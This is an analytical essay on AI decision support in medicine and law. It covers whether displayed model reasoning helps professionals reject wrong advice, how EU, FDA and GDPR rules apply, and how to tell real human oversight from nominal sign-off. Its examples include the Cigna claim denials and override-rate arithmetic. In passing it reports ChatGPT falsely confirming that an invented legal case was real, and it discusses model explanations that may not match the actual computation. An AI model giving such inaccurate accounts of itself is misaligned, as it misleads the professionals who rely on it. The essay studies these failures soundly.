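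Physicians who received a poor recommendation often chose a treatment close to it, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the drugs. These adjusted plans were much better than plans further from the recommendation. One participant reported spending more time on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation left physicians free to think about the patient, while several options took effort to interpret.

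None of the three groups did significantly better than physicians without AI, so the result does not show that AI advice helped overall. The experiment also had no group that saw reasoning, so it does not show that reasoning would have made things worse. Physicians given a single recommendation adopted it about as readily when it was poor as when it was good, and their success came from the cases in which they adjusted the advice.

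Physicians may still want to see reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), they were more willing to rely on a system that visibly checked and corrected its own work. When they rejected its reasoning, they most often complained that it was circular or overthought the problem. The study measured what physicians said they would rely on. Visible self-correction could also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

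### When explanations have helped

Some experiments suggest that explanations can help people avoid following an AI's mistakes. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* examined how people without medical training understood radiology reports. When both the reader's own answer and the AI's prediction were wrong, readers switched to the right answer after seeing an explanation of the prediction. The paper's interpretation is that the explanations made people reflect on their own decisions. However, these readers started with a wrong answer, whereas a doctor who starts with the right one needs to avoid being persuaded to change it.

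In a 2025 study of language models, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources. These findings partly support both Chen and colleagues, who cite the study as a reason to expect that showing reasoning would reduce reliance on wrong answers, and Lim and colleagues, who cite it as evidence that explanations can increase it.

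Sources may help readers catch an error only when they expose it, which would reconcile the benefit of sources with the low resistance to wrong answers that Chanda and colleagues observed. A source that plainly contradicts the answer gives the reader a reason to reject it, but one that is merely on the same topic can make the answer look better than it is. In that study, physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer in the citations kept their correct answers in 23 of 25 cases.

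Lim and colleagues draw on earlier research that helps explain the pattern. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help only when they allow people to verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that people check the answer only if doing so takes little enough effort. A route drawn through a maze meets both conditions, because anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall, and this is much quicker than solving the maze. The short arithmetic problems in Lim and colleagues' own experiment were similar.

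A legal citation can also meet these conditions if the lawyer has time to read the case. A heat map on an X-ray usually does not, because the highlighted area does not establish the diagnosis. The passage about kidney function meets them for the dose but not for the missed tablets. A warning that the recommendation assumes the patient takes every tablet would let the doctor quickly check that assumption against what they know, but none of these experiments tested such a warning.

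### Average accuracy and error catching

Explanations can improve average accuracy without helping anyone catch a mistake. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians were more accurate with explanations, but the study included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their accuracy, whether or not it helps them judge the advice.

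Chanda and colleagues' study included wrong advice, and its counts show how much an average can hide. Physicians initially gave 215 wrong answers, and CORA was right in 171 of those cases and wrong in the other 44. Adding the 48 cases in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong gives 92 wrong recommendations in total. The decisions then divide as follows:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
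|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73.4%) | 577 (89.6%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52.2%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (70.8%) | 608 (82.6%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians' accuracy fell from 52.2% to 33.7%. They abandoned 17 correct answers and did not correct any of the 44 that were wrong from the start. The overall figure still rose by almost 12 points because CORA was right seven times out of eight:

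0.875 × 89.6% + 0.125 × 33.7% ≈ 82.6%

A more accurate tool would make physicians' average accuracy even less informative. Suppose CORA were wrong in only 2% of cases, and physicians were still right 89.6% of the time when it was right but never when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy would be 0.98 × 89.6%, or about 87.8%. That is higher than in the actual study, even though the physicians would no longer be correcting any of the tool's errors.

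Most patients would be better off with that tool, and a hospital might sensibly choose it. But the hospital's doctors would not be providing the protection expected of human oversight, and no one could tell this from the average.

To test whether seeing the reasoning helps professionals catch mistakes, researchers would have to give them wrong advice from a language model, randomly show or hide the reasoning, and count how often they rejected the advice. Jabbour and colleagues ran a similar test with clinicians but used images, while Chen and colleagues used written reasoning but tested lay people. A trial that relied on a good tool's natural mistakes would need many cases, because a tool that is wrong 2% of the time makes only about 20 errors in 1,000 decisions.

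## Does displayed reasoning satisfy the legal requirements?

Displayed reasoning might satisfy the law even if it does little to help professionals catch mistakes, because most of the rules concern the information people must have, not how many errors they catch. The anticoagulant tool's passage about kidney function partly meets some of the requirements but fully meets none.

The rules do not mention chains of thought, and the leading cases on explanation concern credit scores and a sentencing score. The law firm Covington, in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), describes the FDA's guidance as silent on AI, although the guidance lists machine learning among the methods a developer might describe. Answers marked "analysis" in the last column of the table come from applying a rule's wording to a reasoning display, not from a ruling on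 such a display.

| Demand | What the display supplies | What it lacks | What would fill the gap | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the output (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | Stated grounds for the drug and dose | A full list of inputs, and the meaning of any score | An input list and a definition of each score | Analysis; the articles do not yet apply |
| Know the system's limits (Articles 13 and 14; FDA guidance) | At most, an occasional assumption | Error rates, validation results and untested patient groups | Instructions with test results, and a warning about missed tablets | Fairly clear from the texts, which ask for performance information |
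| Review the basis (FDA, Criterion 4) | A link between the kidney result and the dosing rule | Development data, validation and missing inputs | The FDA's recommended disclosures | Analysis; the FDA gives no example with a chain of thought |
| Explain the decision to the affected person (Article 86; GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | Readable text that someone could adapt | The doctor's own reasons, and evidence that the tool followed the stated procedure | A statement from the decision-maker and, for automated decisions, a tested account of the procedure | The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on automated credit checks; the rest is analysis |
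| Verify sources (lawyers' professional duties) | Names of cases or guidelines to look up | Independent confirmation | The original source, read by the professional | The English High Court has settled the duty to check; its application to displays is analysis |

### The case for accepting a display

The best official support for displaying reasoning comes from the FDA, which writes that a clear view of how the software applied its logic to the patient "will aid" the clinician. One of its examples is matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline, which is roughly what the kidney passage does when it puts the normal blood test beside the dosing rule. Another is software that suggests follow-up options for people with chronic lung disease based on their daily step counts. It compares the patient's average with that of similar patients and flags days with missing data.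 A language model could present either comparison readably.

EU law does not prescribe a technique either. Providers can choose how to make the output interpretable, and Article 86 requires a clear and meaningful explanation without specifying its form.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, distinguishes how a judge reaches a decision from how the judge justifies it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but nobody asks which neurons fired in the judge's head. Written reasons are also closer than highlighted text to the material lawyers already use. Górski reports that lawyers were unsure what to make of texts in which software had highlighted the passages that mattered most to its output.

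This is persuasive for the anticoagulant dose, which the doctor can check without knowing what happened inside the model.

But Górski's argument does not allow a professional to simply adopt the software's reasons. He compares a bank that uses a credit score with a court that hears an expert. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, yet a judgment cannot just state that an expert has decided the matter. A doctor who pastes the kidney passage into the record has only reported the tool's opinion and still owes the patient a reason for accepting it. A good justification can also hide the fact that the output depended on something it should not have, such as a defendant's postcode. Górski partly accepts this, since he wants legal justification in addition to technical explanation.

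### What the display leaves out

Reasoning about one patient cannot show how often the tool is wrong, or for which patients. If the developer never tested the anticoagulant tool on people over 85, the kidney passage could still read the same for a patient of 90 as for one of 60. Any statement the model added about its own accuracy would be generated text like the rest. This gap is relatively easy to fill, because a developer that has tested its product properly already has the accuracy figures.

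It is harder to establish that the display describes what the tool did. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the credit-check case before the EU's Court of Justice, the company gave the customer information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, yet its profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Austrian court worried that the right to information would be useless if companies could give incorrect information that nobody could check. The court's expert suggested disclosing a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check what the company had told her.

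The Court requires a concise account of the procedure "actually applied", which is difficult for reasoning displays to provide. A raw chain of thought of several thousand words would probably be too long, and a short summary might not describe the actual procedure. The Court suggested telling the person how different data would have changed the result, which avoids this problem. The ruling covers decisions made solely by automated means, so it is only an analogy for decision support.

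Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own output is not really an explanation. When a user asks for one, the model runs again and generates more text, without access to a record of the computation that produced the first answer. In Mata v. Avianca, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real, and it replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases such as Westlaw.

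Sarkar's argument is strongest for explanations that a user requests after the answer. Experiments have shown that a chain of thought, which comes before the answer, can help to produce it, so Sarkar's "cannot" is too strong in that case. The chain of thought may still leave out the factor that decided the answer.

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to disclose it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes accompanying an explanation with a card that describes its limitations, and suggests that the cards could help organisations comply with Articles 13 and 86. For the anticoagulant tool, a card might state that a second model wrote the summary, that the summary may omit letters the tool has read, and how often changing the kidney result changed the advice in testing. A busy doctor might never open the card, but a hospital committee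 could use it to decide whether the display is worth having.

### Should tools stop showing their reasoning?

Lack and colleagues would discourage developers from showing users a model's reasons at all, and would use AI training to warn people against relying on them. They argue that text in the style of "on reflection, I revise my view" makes software seem to think, and therefore seem like something a person could defer to. People then defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. In one study they describe, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts, which should have exposed the mistake, but they concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

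The best reply comes from another experiment that Lack and colleagues cite, in which Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation, including text from language models, on the diagnosis of skin conditions. Lay participants showed more automation bias when they saw explanations, but experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. A general policy against showing reasons might therefore protect patients who use chatbots but deny specialists explanations they can use critically. It would also hide the contradictions that sometimes alert readers to a problem.

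Sarkar suggests a compromise in which software asked to explain an answer would first state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer. This could suit the anticoagulant case well, because an obvious argument against the drug is that it wears off quickly, so the patient must not miss a dose. But Sarkar's evidence is indirect. It includes research in which guiding questions improved people's reading comprehension.

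A tool could comply with the rules without displaying its reasoning. Instructions, a list of inputs and clear warnings could satisfy Articles 13 and 14. To meet the FDA's fourth criterion, the developer could show which guideline the software applied and how the patient's data matched it, without a generated narrative. The decision-maker could then give the affected person an explanation.

Lack and colleagues would change their minds if researchers showed that displayed reasoning was faithful, useful and better at getting people to reject wrong outputs. That test is stricter than the legal one. Of its three conditions, only faithfulness has a close legal equivalent, which is the Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied".

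### A record of each step

Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that institutions need a record of the reasoning as it occurs, not just a summary written afterwards. The proposed system divides a decision into separate operations, such as retrieving evidence, checking it against rules and challenging the conclusion. It stores the output of each operation in a fixed format and links the entries in a cryptographic chain, so anyone can detect later changes. Another operation then determines whether the case may proceed or must wait for a person.

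Seck tested the system on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to authorise treatment. The paper reports 10 correct decisions, but its case-by-case results show nine. The system sent both wrong decisions to a human reviewer before anyone could act on them.

That result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the system held seven of the 11 cases for review. Seven cases picked at random would include both errors about 38% of the time, or (7 × 6)/(11 × 10). The two comparison systems made more errors and flagged none of them, but they were prompts without an equivalent review mechanism. One of them correctly concluded in a long analysis that a patient did not meet the insurer's criteria, then approved the treatment anyway. A perfect record of that analysis would not explain the approval, though a reviewer who read it would notice the contradiction.

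A language model still writes the text in most of Seck's steps. The cryptographic chain can show that nobody altered this text later, but not that the text describes the model's computation. However, later steps use the stored results of earlier ones, and ordinary program code enforces some of the transitions. An auditor can therefore see which documents the system retrieved and which check failed, even if they cannot see what happens inside each step.

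Such records would help a hospital keep the logs that Article 26 requires and help a regulator reconstruct a decision. Seck treats the AI Act's logging duty as support for recording the reasoning itself, but the Act requires only a record of events. Seck expressly does not claim that the system is legally sufficient for any regulated use.

It also goes beyond decision support by letting some cases proceed without prior review. In the test, these included a decision to uphold an insurer's refusal, which only a 10% sample check might have caught. That could conflict with California's SB 1120, which allows only a qualified professional to deny care on grounds of medical necessity, and a detailed record of the software's reasoning would not resolve the conflict.

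### Tested reliability, explanations and simpler models

A related dispute about medical AI began before reasoning displays became common. Alex John London holds that tested reliability matters more than explanation, and points out that acting on plausible explanations has sometimes harmed patients. Lack and colleagues borrow his comparison with drugs. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed otherwise. London therefore thinks that preferring an AI model that is easier to understand but less accurate could cause avoidable deaths.

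Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. Their best point is that a tool's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output, including whether they recognise exceptions.

London's approach fits the rules on performance. Good trials would supply the accuracy figures that Article 13 requires and much of the evidence the FDA wants for a regulated device. But they would not explain a particular decision to the person it affects, and a judge could not cite a validation study as the reason for a sentence.

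Lack and colleagues report a related 2021 argument by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, who doubt that common explanation methods improve transparency, trust or the detection of bias in individual decisions, and do not accept them as a substitute for rigorous validation. A sensible explanation may falsely reassure a doctor and make them less careful just when the model has failed.

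*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help people understand how a system behaves, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The last benefit has some legal value, since US medical boards expect doctors to have a rationale for following AI advice. But a ready-made rationale also makes it easier for doctors to justify decisions they never properly considered. Ghassemi and colleagues' position would satisfy much the same rules as London's and leaves the same gap for the affected person.

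The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can follow directly. Boris Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, distinguish interpretable AI from "explainable" AI. Interpretable AI makes its decision with a transparent function, while "explainable" AI adds a second function that approximates the black box making the decision. Rudin argues that such an approximation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, people could use it instead of the black box.

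A transparent points score comes closest to meeting the Court of Justice's requirements, because the printed calculation is the procedure the software applied. It also makes the FDA's request for the software's logic easy to meet, though the developer would still need to supply validation results.

London replies that people can misread even a transparent model. Researchers found that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than others, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment lowered their risk. Supporters of interpretability cite this case as a reason to use models whose faults people can see and correct. London answers that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that hospitals should use a model only for the specific task it was tested on. Both sides are partly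 right, because a transparent model makes the pattern visible, but only someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma can interpret it.

Rudin's proposal also has a practical limit, because a simple score works with a few defined inputs and nobody has made an equally transparent language model that reads letters and free-text notes. A score and some dosing rules might still cover most of what is needed to choose an anticoagulant. But they would miss the skipped tablets, as the language model did, unless the developer made adherence an input.

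Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against autonomous black-box systems in medicine, but not against every medical AI that lacks explainability. This distinction favours decision support, though only if the professional actually makes the decision.

### The professional, the affected person and the regulator

For the professional, a reasoning display can be a useful part of compliance but is not enough. The doctor also needs to know the tool's inputs, assumptions and tested weaknesses. If the doctor has that information, the rules probably allow a rationale that the doctor can check, even if it does not accurately describe the model's reasoning. A provider may be on safer ground under Article 14 if it labels the kidney passage "reasons to consider" rather than "how the AI decided", because doctors are more likely to misinterpret the output under the second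 label. No court or regulator has settled this point.

The displayed reasoning is less useful to the affected person. Where Article 86 applies, the person who made the decision is the best source for the explanation. For automated decisions, EU data protection guidelines that Górski cites call for an explanation of which categories of data were used, why they are relevant and how they affect the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the EU's right to an explanation now has substance, and a large part of that substance is the Court's requirement to explain the procedure actually used. A model's unverified summary does not meet that requirement. Neither right covers the anticoagulant patient, but the doctor could still give a good, brief explanation that the software recommended one drug without knowing about the missed tablets, and that the doctor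 chose another because of them.

Thousands of stored passages of reasoning become useful to a regulator if the hospital also keeps the inputs, the model version and the doctors' final decisions. The regulator could then add "often skips tablets" to a sample of old records and run them through the model again. If the advice hardly ever changed, the regulator would have found a weakness that no doctor could have seen in the original display.

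## How can real human control be told from apparent control?

A hospital could give its doctors every explanation the rules require and still not know whether the doctors would reject a bad recommendation. A signed prescription looks the same whether the doctor considered the AI's advice or accepted it without thinking. To tell the difference, the hospital needs to know what real control consists of and how to test for it.

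### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only if they meet four conditions, any of which could fail in the anticoagulant case:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option". So is a doctor's choice of another drug if the pharmacy's software switches the order back at the next refill.
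- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the risk and how to avert it. A doctor who assumes that the tool has allowed for missed tablets does not. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions understanding a system's output but, as Sterz and colleagues point out, not its input.
- Self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can work so dull that attention wanders. A doctor near the end of a night shift may know about the missed tablets and still be unable to concentrate long enough to connect them with the drug.
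- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A doctor whose bonus depends on seeing more patients might have the power, knowledge and concentration to question the recommendation, but not bother.

Time affects control through the other conditions, so it is not on the list. A doctor who has only a few seconds cannot learn enough about the case, and an override button that disappears after a moment gives the doctor very little power.

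According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible. The doctor with the bonus is therefore responsible for the bad prescription even though the oversight failed, but a doctor who could not have known about the missed tablets is not.

Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight, but they do not say how much of each condition is enough. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by its results, meaning how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A hospital needs both approaches, because results show whether oversight is failing and the four conditions help to explain why.

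Neither approach counts a signature alone as real control. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a required approval to a gate, because nothing can happen until the person acts. They argue that having to click "approve" for every decision does not make someone an overseer if they do so without genuine judgement. An overseer has to be prepared to step back from the process and correct it. This is hard for most professionals who use decision support, because their job is both to oversee the process and to keep it moving.

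### Does the tool respond to human reasons?

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), an older philosophical account, covers the system as well as the person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote mainly about weapons that select their own targets, but they meant their two conditions, tracking and tracing, to apply more widely.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. If either had been different, the system should have behaved differently, and in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Their example is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would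 have mislabelled a husky in snow. An anticoagulant tool that recommended the same short-acting drug however often the patient missed tablets would have a similar fault, even if its advice suited most patients.

The definition does not specify which humans' reasons count. Suppose the hospital's managers set the tool to favour the cheapest acceptable drug without telling the doctors. The tool would respond to the managers' reasons, so it might well count as being under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under such control and still pursue bad goals. For decision support, a more useful test is whether the tool responds to the reasons that the professional is supposed to act on, such as the patient's safety.

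Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The condition fails if one group understands the system and another accepts the responsibility. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could easily happen in a clinic. The developer may know that the tool gets no data on missed tablets and expect doctors to allow for them, while the doctors assume that the tool's output already reflects everything important.

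A doctor can ignore an AI tool and prescribe something else, whereas a weapon that selects its own targets may leave nobody able to correct it. The doctor therefore still makes the decision when a tool fails the tracking test, but the patient's safety then depends entirely on the doctor noticing the problem.

### The Cigna denials

In a dispute over the US health insurer Cigna, reviewers allegedly noticed no problems because they barely looked at the claims. Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, citing company documents, that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials would take about 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

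If the figures are right, the doctors cannot have read the patients' files. They may have had full authority to approve payment, but they lacked the knowledge to use it. Their approval of the denials seems to have added almost nothing to a simple rule about treatments and diagnoses. The denials could still have been correct, because such a rule may usually give the right answer.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, alleging that it had rejected claims without the individual examination that state law requires. Cigna called the lawsuit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services went through PxDx review, in a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. The company later told the court that the patients had pleaded no facts showing an unlawful scheme, according to InsuranceNewsNet's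 *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

At the end of March 2025, the judge allowed part of the case to continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived because Cigna's own requirements called for a doctor to evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed the claims for denial of benefits but let the patients amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Three patients failed to show that PxDx had denied their treatment.

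In August 2026 another patient left the case, so two named plaintiffs and a proposed class of other patients remained (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month both sides asked for more time (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). At that point, no court had decided whether Cigna's doctors worked as ProPublica described or whether that would be unlawful.

Outsiders have trouble proving this kind of allegation because the insurer holds the records of what the software did and how long the doctor spent on the claim. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that insurers in some lawsuits have denied that an algorithm handled the patients' claims at all, which patients may find hard to disprove.

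### Can oversight rules make a flawed tool look safe?

A requirement for human review can do harm if nobody checks that the review works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Many allow governments to use algorithms for serious decisions as long as a person has the final say.

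Green argues from evidence that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. In one study of live facial recognition in London, police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. If people cannot catch the errors, a rule requiring human review leaves the errors in place. But the rule reassures the public and the officials who buy the software that the tool is safer, so a government may adopt one that nobody would have accepted without a human reviewer.

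Green finds this pattern in the Loomis case, where the court accepted the use of a risk score because the judge had discretion and would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green argues that there is no reason to use scores that may only confirm what judges would have done anyway. To improve sentencing, scores have to change some sentences, and then the court's reason for accepting them no longer holds.

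This is a good objection to the court's reasoning, but it omits the possibility that a score could prompt a judge to reread the file and find an independent reason for a different sentence. The score would then have changed the outcome without being the reason for it. Whether judges use scores this way is an empirical question, and Green cites evidence that people often do not notice how much an algorithm has influenced them.

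Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on oversight is mixed, and that it would be a mistake to abandon oversight before working out what makes it effective. They and Green both cite a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The critical care physicians in the sepsis experiment also improved on poor advice, although they did no better overall than physicians without AI. Much of Green's evidence concerns numerical predictions, which are harder to check than a legal citation.

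The strength of Green's objection also depends on the law. The AI Act requires human oversight in addition to accuracy and risk management, so a provider cannot use a reviewer to excuse an inaccurate system. The objection applies more strongly to the US exemption for decision support software, which relies on professionals being able to review a tool's advice but does not require anyone to show that they do.

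Green would keep people involved in decisions, but would require an agency to show that a tool was suitable and that people could in fact oversee it, then obtain public approval before using it. Even perfect oversight would not satisfy Green in every case, because some uses, such as police facial recognition, might be unjust however accurate they became. That objection has little bearing on an anticoagulant tool, but the demand for evidence is relevant, and a hospital could accept it without sharing Green's pessimism about what the evidence would show.

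### Who gets the blame?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when oversight of a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system. Elish compares the person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer stopped protecting the pilots from dangerous manoeuvres. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sense of what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid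 and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

The French investigators described a combination of causes, including the design of the system's feedback and the crew's training, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

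Green describes a similar reaction in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the software.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known about the software error, and both the lawsuits and the press blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation. Elish therefore expects operators to take the blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. The article is about public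 perceptions of fault and does not examine legal liability in detail.

Sometimes the nearest human deserves the blame. The lawyers in Ayinde had every opportunity to search for the cases they cited. Sterz and colleagues' first three conditions help to distinguish fair blame from unfair blame. A doctor who has half an hour with a patient and ignores what the patient says also deserves blame. If the clinic allows only thirty seconds and the doctor cannot see the software's inputs, most of the responsibility lies with the people who set up the clinic that way.

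People whose control is only nominal may sense that they lack real control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those who had one. An organisation that keeps a reviewer mainly to take responsibility may therefore have a reviewer who does not feel responsible, while the public and perhaps a court still hold that person to account.

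### Why the number of overrides proves little

The number of times a hospital's doctors override recommendations does not show whether they override the right ones, though the hospital might cite it as evidence that they are in control. Green reports that makers of risk scores point to overrides as evidence of human judgement, and that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated.

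Suppose two clinics use the same tool on 1,000 cases each, and the tool is wrong in 100 of them. The doctors at each clinic override 50 recommendations.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 5 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 45 |
| Catch rate | 40 of 100 (40%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| False override rate | 10 of 900 (1.1%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
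| Errors that remain | 60 + 10 = 70 | 95 + 45 = 140 |

The remaining errors are the wrong recommendations the doctors accepted plus the right ones they overrode. If the doctors had accepted every recommendation, there would have been 100 errors. Clinic A's doctors prevented 30 of them, while Clinic B's added 40.

Clinic B's doctors overrode 5% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, so their overrides were unrelated to whether the tool was wrong. Choosing 50 cases at random would have given the same result on average. It would catch ten or more of the wrong recommendations only about 2% of the time, so Clinic A's 40 were almost certainly not luck.

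These totals assume that a doctor who overrides a wrong recommendation then makes the right decision, which may not happen. If a quarter of Clinic A's 40 good overrides led to a different mistake, 80 errors would remain instead of 70. The totals also assume that overriding a right recommendation always produces a wrong decision, which is probably too harsh in medicine, where a second drug is often nearly as good as the first.

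Under both assumptions, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overridden recommendations are wrong. A third clinic that overrode 20 wrong and 30 right recommendations would have a catch rate of 20% and a false override rate of 3.3%. This is much better than chance, so its doctors can evidently detect some of the tool's mistakes, but 110 errors would remain, more than if they had followed the tool every time.

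Even that clinic might do more good than harm if the 20 errors it caught would have caused strokes and the 30 it introduced only meant that patients got a slightly less convenient drug. A hospital should therefore record how serious each error is, as well as the number of errors.

Like the reliance measures in the dermatology study, these rates work only if somebody knows which recommendations were wrong. In ordinary practice, nobody does.

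### Time and authority

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, observe that human review can exist in name only if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. A hospital can use records it probably already has to check whether its reviewers had enough time and authority.

The time test compares how long a professional spends on each case with how long a proper check takes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two sets of 41 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating.

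A sensible benchmark is the time the same professionals need to make the decision without the tool. Looking up a precedent takes less time than finding it, so Green's claim that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own is too strong as a general rule. But if a doctor normally needs ten minutes to choose an anticoagulant and approves the tool's choice in twenty seconds, the hospital should find out which parts of the work the doctor has dropped. It should also check how review times vary between cases, because a doctor who spends the same twenty seconds on simple and complicated cases is probably not examining either.

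The time test can expose apparent control, but it cannot establish real control, because a recommendation may stay on the screen for a long time while the doctor answers the phone.

To test authority, the hospital can compare the steps needed to accept a recommendation with the steps needed to refuse one. If accepting takes one click and refusing takes a written reason and a supervisor's approval, a tired doctor has an incentive to accept. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to report each override may avoid overriding when they doubt they can explain it well. A doctor can correctly suspect that something is wrong with a patient and still struggle to explain why. But having to give a reason might prevent careless overrides like those at Clinic B, and Green lists such requirements among the measures researchers should evaluate.

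The hospital also has to find out what happens after a doctor overrides the system. It could follow a sample of overrides through to the pharmacy and check which drug each patient received. It could also check whether managers reverse overrides, and whether doctors who frequently override the system get worse appraisals. Anonymous interviews would help, because staff may know about penalties that don't appear in any policy.

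### Planted errors

A hospital can plant errors so that it knows which recommendations are wrong. It prepares realistic cases for which specialists have agreed on the right decision, attaches wrong recommendations to some of these cases, and mixes them with cases where the recommendation is right. Similarly, airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A hospital would have to use invented patients or ensure that no planted recommendation could reach a real patient.

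The correct recommendations matter as much as the wrong ones, because a doctor who rejected every recommendation would have a catch rate of 100%. With both kinds, the hospital can calculate the two rates from the clinic example.

The type of error matters too. A dose ten times too high tests whether the doctor is paying attention. Other cases should test whether doctors can catch errors the tool makes because it lacks information. As with the anticoagulant patient, an actor could mention missed tablets that are not in the record. A clinic might do well on the first kind of error and badly on the second, and an overall catch rate would not show the difference.

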